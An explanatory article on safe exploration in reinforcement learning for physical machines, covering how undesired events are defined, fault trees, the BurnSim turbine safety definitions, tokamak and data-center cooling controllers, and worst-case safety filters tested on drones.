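# Safe exploration in robots, vehicles and machines: what counts as an undesired event

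## Exploration in physical systems and what an undesired event is

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. Safe exploration is the problem of letting such a program learn without causing events that people want to avoid, and it matters most when the program controls a machine.

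For example, a robot arm might learn to push a glass across a table to a mark near the far edge. The state consists of the arm's joint angles and the position of the glass. An action is a small movement of the gripper. The reward grows as the glass nears the mark, and an episode ends when the glass stands on the mark, a minute has passed, or the glass falls to the floor. If the glass falls, someone has to sweep up and fetch another before training can continue.

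The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r at each step. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the start, P is unknown. The learner has no data on how far the glass slides when the gripper pushes twice as fast, and unless someone supplies that information, it can get it only by pushing that fast. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A learner that never explored would repeat the first push that worked tolerably well and never find a better one.

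The simplest exploration method is called epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the learner picks an action at random; otherwise it picks the action that looks best so far. If the arm chooses ten actions a second and ε is 0.05, it makes a random movement every two seconds on average, even when the glass is at the edge.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that a bad move in an Atari game loses some points or lets an enemy land a hit, but a bad move in the real world can destroy the learner or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Epsilon-greedy makes no attempt to avoid such moves. The paper adds that cleverer strategies, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, might be worse than random ones. With the glass, for example, random twitches to the left and right partly cancel out, while a steady push to the right sends it to the floor.

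The rest of the difference comes from physics. A heavy arm takes time to stop after the command, and a hot part stays hot for minutes, whatever the next action is. People reach across tables without warning, and restarting the system doesn't heal a cut hand.

Engineers call a machine of this kind a cyber-physical system. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* as a system that integrates computation with physical processes and whose behavior depends on both. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart electricity grid as examples. In the case of the arm, nobody can tell from the software alone whether the glass will fall, because that depends as much on the friction of the tabletop as on the code.

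### The problem as stated in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration as one of five research problems and asked how to keep exploratory actions from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This wording allows some damage if the learning is worth more, so a few broken glasses might be acceptable if a robot arm becomes skilled. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. When they wrote the paper, nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive learning methods they reviewed with deep neural networks.

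Their other example was a robot helicopter. Its designers can leave the learning algorithm unchanged and add a hard-coded rule that overrides the policy whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground, spinning the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues granted that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubted that it would work for a learner that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there are too many ways to fail to list them all.

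The doubt also applies to smaller machines. Elsewhere in the paper, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving the box. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but would then need others for the electrical socket and the wall. Even the helicopter's rule, the easy case, works only because somebody has chosen what height counts as "too close".

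Amodei and colleagues outlined several more general remedies. A learner could encounter dangerous situations in simulation first. It could explore freely only where even the worst action leaves time for a rescue, as when a quadcopter flies high above the ground. It could also ask a person before each risky action, though they noted that the learner might need to explore too often or too fast for a person to judge.

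### Where the trial and error happens now

Much of this exploration has since moved to simulation, where dropping a glass does no damage. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes training runs in which thousands of simulated robots practice in parallel on graphics processors.

Policies trained in simulation can fail when a robot touches real objects, because simulators only approximate friction, the give of soft materials and the delay of motors. A policy may also come to depend on numerical quirks of the simulator that don't exist in reality. A grasp that holds in the simulator can slip on the real robot. In one cabinet-handling experiment that Gao and colleagues report, a policy trained in an exact digital copy of the scene succeeded every time in simulation but 25% of the time on the real cabinet. Training on a range of similar but inexact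 scenes raised the real success rate to 90%, so the gap can be narrowed, but someone still had to try the policy on a real cabinet to measure it.

Researchers therefore still let robots learn contact-rich tasks on hardware. The survey describes SERL, a system that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes. Its successor, HIL-SERL, starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and lets a person step in during practice. Its average success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for a policy that only imitated people. In a third project, sixteen two-armed robots pooled their experience to train one policy, and each method being compared used about 60 robot-hours of practice.

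Even in these short times, a robot takes many actions. At ten actions a second, it takes 15,000 in 25 minutes. A final success rate of 100% also does not measure how many objects the robot dropped or how often a person caught its mistakes during training. Gao and colleagues conclude from the HIL-SERL work that safe exploration still requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

### Hazard, event, harm and failure

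Four things can go wrong with the glass, and everyday speech runs them together.

Suppose a robot arm is pushing a glass across a table to a mark. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The glass is in a hazardous position if it is two centimeters from the table's edge and the arm is still pushing. Harm is injury to people or damage to the machine, property or surroundings, such as a cut foot, a bent gripper or broken glass. An undesired event is one that the system's designers, users or regulators have specified should be avoided. Task failure means only that the glass did not reach the mark.

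Undesired events, harm and task failure do not imply one another. The glass may fall onto a carpet and survive, which is an undesired event but causes no harm. If the gripper cracks the glass in the middle of the table, the harm doesn't count as an undesired event if the designers considered only falls from the edge. An arm that never moves fails every episode but breaks nothing. An arm can also complete its task by delivering the glass to the mark, yet sweep a second glass to the floor.

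The designers also choose how early the event occurs. They can specify it as the glass leaving the table, which is easy to recognize, but by then it is too late to prevent the fall. Or they can specify it as the glass crossing a line five centimeters from the edge. This leaves time to act, unless the glass is already sliding too fast for any action to stop it, in which case the state is unrecoverable. However, many crossings would have ended harmlessly, and if the mark lies beyond the line, the arm cannot do its job without causing the event it is supposed to avoid.

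Varshney and Alemzadeh define harm more narrowly. They count an undesired outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so small mishaps are not safety issues. By that standard, a chipped tumbler might not count. Even with a threshold, they admit, a typical cyber-physical system has so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone ask people to rate the severity of each.

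### The "top event" of a fault tree

The term "undesired event" comes from fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, describes the procedure. The engineer writes an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, at the top of a diagram. The engineer then traces this "top event" back to its causes, and those to their own causes, until the branches end in component failures, human mistakes or software errors. Logic gates join the levels and show whether any one cause is enough to produce the event above (an OR gate) or all of them have to occur together (an AND gate).

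For the arm, the top event might be "the glass leaves the table". It happens if the arm pushes the glass off OR a person knocks it off. The arm pushes it off if the glass is near the edge AND the gripper moves outwards AND the monitor that should stop the arm fails. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the arm from pushing the glass off.

Everything below the top event in a fault tree depends on how the engineer words that event. A tree for "the glass leaves the table" has no branch for a gripper that crushes the glass. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only one top event, and only the causes that the analyst judges realistic. The second limit is a problem for machines that explore, because a learner tries actions that no analyst would have thought worth including. The learner may also make the tree's probability calculations wrong. Engineers can multiply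 the probabilities below an AND gate when the causes are independent, but the reward leads the learner to move the glass towards the edge and the gripper outwards at the same time.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an older manual for the nuclear industry, describes another choice that engineers have to make before the analysis. They have to decide whether they are concerned about the system not accomplishing its task or about it failing in a hazardous way, because the two may call for different definitions of the system. They also have to decide where the system ends. For example, a glass falling off a table is the undesired event itself if the system ends at the table, but only one cause of a worse event if the system includes the floor and a barefoot person.

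### What research on safe learning left undefined

Research on safe reinforcement learning took over the engineers' problem but mostly skipped their first step. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, searched for papers on safe reinforcement learning from January 2017 to August 2022. They narrowed 418 papers to 72 that proposed a method and tested it, then catalogued what each one treated as a danger. They found 178 "risk factors" but, to their knowledge, the literature had never explicitly defined risk as a broad phenomenon.

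In 148 of the catalog's 178 cases, the main victim was the learner itself, through damage or through being unable to reach its goal. Bystanders and surroundings came up far less often. Sixty-seven cases had no real-world consequences because the experiment was an abstract exercise, such as a grid of squares with holes in it. The researchers found no risk factor they could class as very rare (a probability under 1%), although a machine that works every day will meet such events sooner or later. They assigned these labels by their own judgment, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture. The catalog also stops in 2022. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues defines hazard, risk, constraint and violation separately.

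Villalobos-Arias and colleagues proposed a definition of exploration risk that uses two thresholds. Let K(s, a) be the learner's confidence, between 0 and 1, that it knows what action a does in state s, and let U be the immediate reward plus the value of the resulting state. A set of outcomes is an exploration risk if, for each of them, K is below a threshold k and U is below a threshold u. In other words, the learner has not tried the action enough, and the result would be bad. Experience raises K, so the risk can disappear as the learner explores. The mathematics does not set u, and their definition of a risk factor accordingly begins with an "externally defined outcome".

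In practice, the learner usually receives the outside definition as a cost signal, a second number alongside the reward. In the simplest form, the cost is 1 at each step where the undesired event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the total over an episode is the number of events. A fault tree treats its top event the same way, as something that either happens or doesn't. This signal is easy to compute, but it leaves out how severe the event was and any damage the sensors miss. If the event is "something breaks", a broken tumbler and a broken wrist on the robot's own arm both add 1, even though the tumbler is cheap, and a crack that no sensor registers adds 0.

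### Questions for any physical learner

Developers of small drones have tried framing such matters as questions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) describe a framework in which developers give evidence that a system is safe instead of only asserting it. When asked whether the system could detect situations outside its training, one developer replied that they had no complete answer. A shorter set of questions is enough to compare undesired events.

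**What does the system measure?** A camera above the table can show where the glass is but can't detect a hairline crack, so a rule against cracking glasses would need another sensor or a person to inspect them.

The line that defines an undesired event may be the table's edge, a point five centimeters before it, or a limit on the speed of the glass. The right line can also change. According to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), constraints may be incomplete at design time, and fixed ones may become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. For example, a five-centimeter margin may be too small when the tabletop is wet.

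The engineer who defines undesired events in the cost signal may not be the person who owns the glasses or walks barefoot in the kitchen. Sometimes nobody has written down what counts as undesired. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with that case, in which the learner has to infer both the cost and its permitted level.

**How many events are tolerable?** The strictest requirement allows no undesired events at any step. A looser one limits the average per episode (a cost budget), so a robot arm can meet it and still break three glasses in one bad run. A third limits the probability of an event. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one form of this requirement, in which the system must stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, an arm that only just meets the requirement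 still leaves the safe set in about one run out of a hundred. The value of δ has to be chosen, and the risk people accept varies by application. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that societies accept hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles and only tens in commercial aircraft.

The acceptable number of undesired events may differ during and after training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as satisfying the constraints in both periods. If the limit was zero throughout, a robot arm that broke forty glasses in training and none since does not meet that definition, though its owner may find the result acceptable. The limit therefore needs to be set separately for the learner and the finished policy.

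## A gas turbine: damage defined by a reward threshold

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to turn a generator. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the pressure in the combustion chamber can start to oscillate, which engineers call humming. EPRI's *Tuning Approaches for DLN Combustor Performance and Reliability* (2005), a guide from a US research institute for the electricity industry, reports that vibration has damaged the chamber's lining, and that in some turbines the duct behind the chamber failed and the turbine blades were also damaged.

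A learning program rewarded for power will therefore move towards the humming. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used this conflict to test an early formal definition of safe exploration. They worked at Siemens, which makes such turbines. They defined damage by a reward threshold instead of a list of undesired events. The designer writes one reward for the whole job and chooses a number τ, and any step with a reward below τ counts as damage.

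### BurnSim, a turbine in two numbers

Their simulated turbine, BurnSim, has a state of only two numbers: the fuel f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h, which is 0 or more. At each step the learner lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it the same or raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.95. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming h′ and the reward r are

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5) / 5)²

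and the threshold τ is −1.

The first equation multiplies the humming by 2f′ at every step, so humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5, stays constant at 0.5, and decays below 0.5 to a floor of f′/5. In the second equation, 4f′² rewards power and the other squared term penalizes humming above the floor.

Suppose the turbine is running at fuel 0.95 with humming of 1.0. The reward is 3.58, close to the maximum of 3.61, so nothing looks wrong. The learner then cuts the fuel at every step. The table shows what happens when the humming starts at 1.0 and when it starts at 0.3.

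| Step | Fuel | Humming (from 1.0) | Reward | Humming (from 0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 0.30 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.14 | 0.54 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.06 | 2.56 | 0.92 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7.34 | 0.18 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 10.28 | −2.15 | 3.08 | 1.61 |

If humming starts at 1.0 and the learner takes the most cautious action available five times in a row, the fifth reward is still below −1, which counts as damage.

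No other sequence of actions does better. If the next five fuel levels are f₁ to f₅, the humming after five steps is at least 2⁵ × f₁f₂f₃f₄f₅. Fuel falls by at most 0.05 a step, so the first four levels are at least 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the humming is at least 14.69f₅. The penalty for humming is then at least 8.40f₅², while the power term adds only 4f₅², so the fifth reward is at most −4.40f₅². Since f₅ is at least 0.70, the fifth reward is at most −2.15, and using more fuel only lowers it.

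If the humming starts at 0.3, the same fuel cuts avoid the damage. The humming peaks at 5.29 as the fuel falls to 0.5, and the lowest reward on the way is −0.08.

At fuel 0.95, the turbine can recover from humming of 0.40 but not from 0.41. The reward is 3.61 in both cases, so an operator who watched only the reward would get no warning. At that fuel level, the reward would not drop below −1 until the humming reached 10.9.

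### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

Hans and colleagues based their definitions on the gap between when damage becomes certain and when it happens. A transition is one step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It is fatal if its reward is below the threshold τ. An action is fatal in a given state if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.

A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. In other words, the state is unrecoverable, like that of a glass already sliding too fast to stop. In the turbine, fuel of 0.95 with humming of 1.0 is a supercritical state.

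A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state. For example, a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 0.3 is critical. Cutting the fuel saves the turbine, but keeping it the same for one step raises the humming to 0.57, where damage can no longer be avoided.

All other states are safe. At fuel 0.40 with humming of 0.08, for instance, the learner can choose any of the three actions and still recover. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, meaning actions that cannot cause a fatal transition or lead out of the safe states. From any critical state, it returns to a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition.

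Under these definitions, an action is fatal if it has any chance of causing damage. BurnSim has no randomness, so each action has exactly one result. But in a real plant a valve can stick at any time, so there may be no safe states left. Researchers working on flying robots handle this by assuming a limit on the size of disturbances and computing the unsafe set under that limit.

### How the learner stays out of trouble

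Exploration can be safe only if a safe policy exists and the learner starts in a safe state. Even then, epsilon-greedy exploration is unsafe because it takes random actions. Hans and colleagues added a safety function, a backup policy and a rule for the order of exploration.

The safety function estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the learner takes an action and then hands over to the backup policy. If the estimate is below −1, the learner does not take the action. For cutting fuel when fuel is at 0.95 and humming is at 1.0, the correct value is −11.3, because humming keeps rising until fuel falls to 0.55. Engineers can rarely write such a function in advance, so the learner fits it to the steps it has already taken.

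The backup policy takes over when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state and cannot pick a safe action. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can do this job. The one in the first experiment was a single rule: raise the fuel if it is at or below 0.4, and otherwise lower it. Where no such controller exists, the learner can train a backup policy on the worst reward to come:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

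Here Q(s, a) is the lowest reward that will ever follow action a in state s, if the learner chooses every later action to keep that lowest reward as high as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards together, which can hide damage. The five rewards after the start in the table's first run add up to 5.38. Five steps at fuel 0.5 with the least possible humming earn 5.0, so a learner that looked five steps ahead and added the rewards would prefer the run that damages the turbine. The lowest reward is −2.15 in the first run and 1.0 in the run at fuel 0.5.

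The learner also expands the area it explores gradually. The starting state has level 0, and each new state found by exploring gets a level one higher than the state before it. The learner tries every action the safety function allows at one level before it moves to the next. A new state reached under the backup policy keeps the current level. To get back to states with untried actions, the learner either searches a graph of the steps it has seen or trains a separate policy for navigation.

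Hans and colleagues ran two explorations. One used the hand-written backup rule and the graph. The other used the learned navigation and a backup policy learned from 324 steps by a teacher. Neither produced a reward below −1. The second explored less because its backup policy was weaker, and the safety function ruled out some harmless actions.

They then trained policies on the collected data. With dynamic programming, which computes the best action in each recorded state, the average reward was 1.164 for the first exploration and 1.132 for the second. With Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which uses a neural network to generalize between states, the average was 1.166 for both explorations, equal to the optimum.

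This result is better than it may seem, because a learner that stayed at or below half fuel would have been safe but would never have found the best policy. A turbine held at fuel 0.5 with the least humming earns 1.0 per step, and lower fuel earns less. To average 1.166, a policy must spend some time above 0.5, where the humming grows, and then back off. However, BurnSim is a noiseless simulation with only two state variables and twenty fuel levels.

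### Profit and damage on one scale

The definition's weakness is that it uses a single reward to measure both how well the turbine performs and whether it is being damaged.

At fuel 0.95, humming of 8 gives a reward of 1.17, about the same as the optimal average, because the high output offsets the vibration in the reward. At fuel 0.3, the same humming gives −2.16 and counts as damage. A safe learner that looks ahead avoids much of this problem, since it would never reach humming of 8 at fuel 0.95, which is far past the point of no return. But even within the territory that the learner can safely use, the limit on humming rises from 5.9 at fuel 0.3 to 7.2 at fuel 0.5. Hans and colleagues give no physical reason why the metal should withstand more vibration when the turbine's output is higher.

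The limit also depends on prices. If the price of electricity doubled and the designer changed 4f² to 8f² to match, the limit at half fuel would rise from 7.2 to 8.8, even though the turbine's metal would be the same. Changing τ could restore the old limit at one fuel level, but not at every level.

Real turbines have protective limits that do not depend on revenue. According to EPRI, their protective systems compare pressure pulsations with preset levels and, depending on severity, reduce the load or shut the turbine down. These settings are typically too cautious and interrupt efficient running unnecessarily.

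The definition doesn't capture slow wear well, because it checks each step separately and so only covers damage that happens at a particular step. At fuel 0.5, humming neither grows nor shrinks, so a BurnSim turbine could run forever with humming of 6.0, sixty times the minimum for that fuel level. The reward would be −0.39 at every step and the state would count as safe, although a real machine would wear out.

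Turbine operators face this trade-off in practice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Siemens article on the German science news service idw, describes a learning system for turbines and reports that larger oscillations increase wear and that lower emissions usually mean a shorter service life. A designer could include accumulated vibration in the state, but would then have to decide how much of a turbine's life the learner may use up.

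### From BurnSim to real turbines

The 2008 paper ended with the aim of applying the method to a real plant. Siemens later put learned controllers on turbines, but relied on recorded data. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* credits the approach to Volkmar Sterzing and to Steffen Udluft, who co-wrote the BurnSim paper. The system adjusts combustion valves continuously and cuts nitrogen oxide emissions by about 10%. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) counts four turbines that use it. The version Siemens described in 2017 needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it could make useful changes by itself.

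Trial and error on the humming itself has so far taken place at a smaller scale. In *Deep reinforcement learning for adaptive control of thermoacoustic instabilities*, Akoush, Vignat and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a laboratory burner at Stanford. A microphone picks up the oscillation, a loudspeaker plays it back with a delay, and the controller sets the delay and volume. After training at one operating condition, the controller reduced the humming across the burner's whole range. With training at three more conditions, the reduction reached 40 decibels, a hundredfold drop in pressure amplitude. The researchers had already run the burner through its unstable range to map it, with humming of up to about 150 decibels. Humming was the normal starting point in their experiment, and the controller's task was to stop it.

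### Where fusion devices draw the line

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields for fusion research. If the plasma is taller than it is wide, any vertical drift grows exponentially, much as the turbine's humming does above half fuel, unless a controller counters it. When control fails, the plasma collapses in a disruption that can put heavy loads on the structure. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 plasma shots on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, ended in disruption, and that vertical drift caused 77% of those disruptions.

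The researchers trained their controller in simulation and ended an episode when the plasma was 5 cm off center. The reward at each step is the reduction in distance from the center. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so losing the plasma lowers the total only by the distance it drifted, with no extra penalty for reaching 5 cm. Nor is 5 cm a damage limit, because in a later simulated test the researchers told the controller to move the plasma that far off center and back. To protect the real machine, they stopped updating the trained policy and gave it control only during preset fractions of a second, after which the usual controller took over again. The policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten shots, but in one of them its control grew visibly worse when the plasma current began to fall.

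In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) deliberately included damage in the reward. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to plan how to shut down a plasma on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The planner loses 5 points for each step of delay, 1,000 for crossing a soft limit and 50,000 for crossing a hard limit. One step beyond a hard limit therefore carries the same penalty as 10,000 steps of delay, which a faster shutdown can hardly offset. The penalty for crossing a limit applies only if the probability of crossing it is above 5%, since avoiding every conceivable violation would make the shutdown too slow.

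The limits cover quantities such as plasma density that correlate with disruptions, sometimes only weakly. One of the planned shots still disrupted, because a small error in the plasma's position made it about ten times more unstable. Wang and colleagues added random position errors to the training, and all four shots on the final day ended below their target current. The team also graded severity by the current at which the plasma collapsed. In an unoptimized shutdown, this was about 80 kiloamperes, while the target was 40, a level at which a collapse does little harm. One early shot disrupted after reaching the target. BurnSim's yes-or-no threshold could not have distinguished that from a disruption at full current.

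*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) separates success and failure more cleanly. The simulated plasma is the size of the one planned for ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a failed step scores −1, so a failed step always scores lower than an ordinary one. An episode ends if the plasma's stored energy leaves the range from 100 to 700 megajoules, or if the simulator cannot solve its equations. The second condition is a software failure and need not correspond to damage in a real tokamak.

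### Where cooling systems draw the line

Cooling a data center less saves electricity but risks overheating, which is the undesired event. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine energy use and overheating in one reward. For each temperature sensor, the reward subtracts a multiple of ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the safety threshold. This penalty rises smoothly. With the multiple set to 1, it is 0.64 a tenth of a degree below the threshold and 0.74 a tenth of a degree above, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small violation.

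The controller nevertheless ran for 2,000 hours in a working data center without any violation and saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy. It had learned from the existing controllers' logs, not by experimenting on the live system. The researchers compared it with other methods on a separate testbed of 22 servers because violations are unacceptable in commercial data centers. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learner that also avoids experiments on the plant, by trying its actions in a physics model of the building.

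A backup policy close to the 2008 design has also been used in live experiments. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mankowitz and colleagues tested a controller from DeepMind and Google at two commercial sites and saved about 9% and 13% of the energy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system returns control to the building's existing rules when no available action is safe. The survey also distinguishes limits on actions, which the controller can always respect, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict.

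*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) takes the temperature limit out of the reward and instead requires a separate function C(s, a) to stay below a threshold. The system replaces any action outside the safe set with the nearest one inside it, and tests each policy in a simulated copy of the data center before deployment. Some evidence supports correcting actions directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a controller that first imitated existing practice and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It caused far fewer temperature violations than controllers that relied on penalties in the reward, and still saved a substantial amount of power. The same review finds that evidence from working data centers lags behind the algorithms.

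## Flying robots: forbidden regions and crashes made on purpose

In the turbine's reward, high output could make up for vibration. Drone designers usually rule out such a tradeoff by specifying an unsafe set, the states that the drone must never enter, whatever the reward. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a small four-rotor drone called the Crazyflie must stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle and the edge of its arena.

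A limit on position is not enough, because a drone takes time to stop. Suppose a drone is 2 m above the ground, descending at 4 m/s, and its motors can decelerate it at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 16/10 = 1.6 m, so it stops 40 cm above the ground. If a downdraft cuts the deceleration to 3.5 m/s², the drone needs 2.3 m to stop, so its state is already unrecoverable at 2 m and it will hit the ground even at full thrust.

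Control engineers therefore work with two sets. The unsafe set contains every state with a height of zero or less. A larger set around it contains every combination of height and speed from which the drone is not guaranteed to avoid the unsafe set. The table gives the height the drone needs to stop from different speeds.

| Descent speed | No downdraft | Downdraft of 1.5 m/s² | Downdraft of 3 m/s² |
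|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.14 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.57 m | 1.00 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.29 m | 2.25 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.60 m | 2.29 m | 4.00 m |

The set to avoid grows with the disturbance that the designer assumes, even though the ground is in the same place in all three columns. In a room 2.8 m high, a designer who allows for a downdraft of 3 m/s² has to forbid descending at 4 m/s at any height. A designer who allows for 5 m/s² has to forbid every descent, because the motors could not slow the drone.

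### The best thrust against the worst wind

The braking formula works only for simple cases. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the larger set. It treats the flight as a game in which the controller tries to keep the drone out of the unsafe set and an opponent, the disturbance, tries to push it in. The disturbance stands for wind and any other force that the model leaves out. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value of the game is

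V(x) = min over d of max over u of [ the lowest l(x(t)) at any time t ≥ 0 ]

where u is the thrust over time and d is any disturbance within the assumed bound, which may react to the thrust. V(x) is the smallest clearance the drone will have if it flies as well as possible and the wind is as bad as possible. In the braking example, V is 0.4 m without the downdraft and −0.29 m with it. The drone can stay out of the unsafe set if V is at least zero. The turbine's learned backup policy followed similar logic, since it looked at the lowest reward to come and not at the total.

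To compute V, a program lays a grid over the states, starts from l and works backwards in small time steps, choosing the best thrust against the worst disturbance at each grid point. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, height and speed together need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, put the practical limit at five or six variables.

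A safety filter then uses V to supervise the learner. While V is above zero, the robot is inside the safe region, and the filter passes the learner's commands to the motors unchanged, however badly the learner flies. When V reaches zero, at the region's boundary, the filter replaces those commands with the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance.

### A drone that started by falling

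Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested such a filter on real drones. They reduced the problem to vertical flight, so the state was height and vertical speed. A separate controller kept the drone from drifting sideways. The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The learner adjusted the weights that turned errors in height and speed into thrust.

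In the first experiment, the researchers set all the weights to zero and started the learner in mid-air. It first switched off the thrust, and the drone fell. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone stopped and hovered a little above the ground. For the next half minute or so, control passed back and forth between the filter and the learner. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb. The drone never crashed, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following a target that jumped between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

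The filter slowed the learning because, while it was in control, the data showed how the drone responded to the filter's commands and contained little information about how it would respond to the learner's.

This experiment used a fixed disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction, the same size as the first downdraft in the table. In the second experiment, the program estimated the bound from flight data. After 10 seconds of flight, it fitted a statistical model of the disturbance, took the range that should contain the true value with 95% probability at each state, and recomputed the safe set, all in about two seconds. The new set was too permissive because the model had so few data points. As a second safeguard, the program kept checking whether the forces it measured fitted the model. When they came close to the edge of the predicted range, the filter took over and kept the drone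 away from the ground. A set computed from 20 seconds of data was smaller than the faulty one but larger than the original, and the drone went back to following its target.

The third experiment tested that safeguard with a fan, which the researchers switched on after about 45 seconds. Without the safeguard, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, although its filter already allowed for disturbances of 2 m/s². With the safeguard, it stayed out of the windy region for the rest of the flight. The fan blew mainly sideways. To hold its position, the drone had to use more of its motors' power for sideways control, which disturbed its vertical flight, so a designer who considered only downward wind would have missed the danger.

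These demonstrations used a two-variable model and a room full of tracking cameras, so they provide little evidence of how often such a filter fails. But they showed that a real drone could start with a useless policy and learn without crashing.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The usual objection to these filters is that they guard against a worst case that almost never happens. A bound large enough to cover that case rules out most of what a drone would need to try in order to learn, and at the extreme it prevents the drone from flying at all.

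Later experiments support the complaint. In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had to descend between obstacles in changing wind with an unknown payload. With a filter designed for the worst case, the drone avoided the obstacles in all 26 flights but never reached the goal, because the filter sent it up out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. Tonkens and colleagues tested a worst-case filter in a simulated city. There were no violations in 50 flights, but the drone often never left its starting area.

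Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, measured the loss on a real Crazyflie drone. It flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls. With a fixed worst-case bound, the filter accepted only 25% of the learner's actions inside the canyon. Because the learner skipped its training step whenever the filter rejected an action, it learned least in the canyon, where flying was hardest.

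One way to address this is to update the bound from data, as Fisac and colleagues did in their second experiment. When Hadjiloizou and colleagues predicted the disturbance from recent flight data, the filter accepted 63% of the actions. However, the learner's goal was to imitate the backup controller, so the experiment shows that a tighter bound lets through more training data, but not that the learner found a better way to fly.

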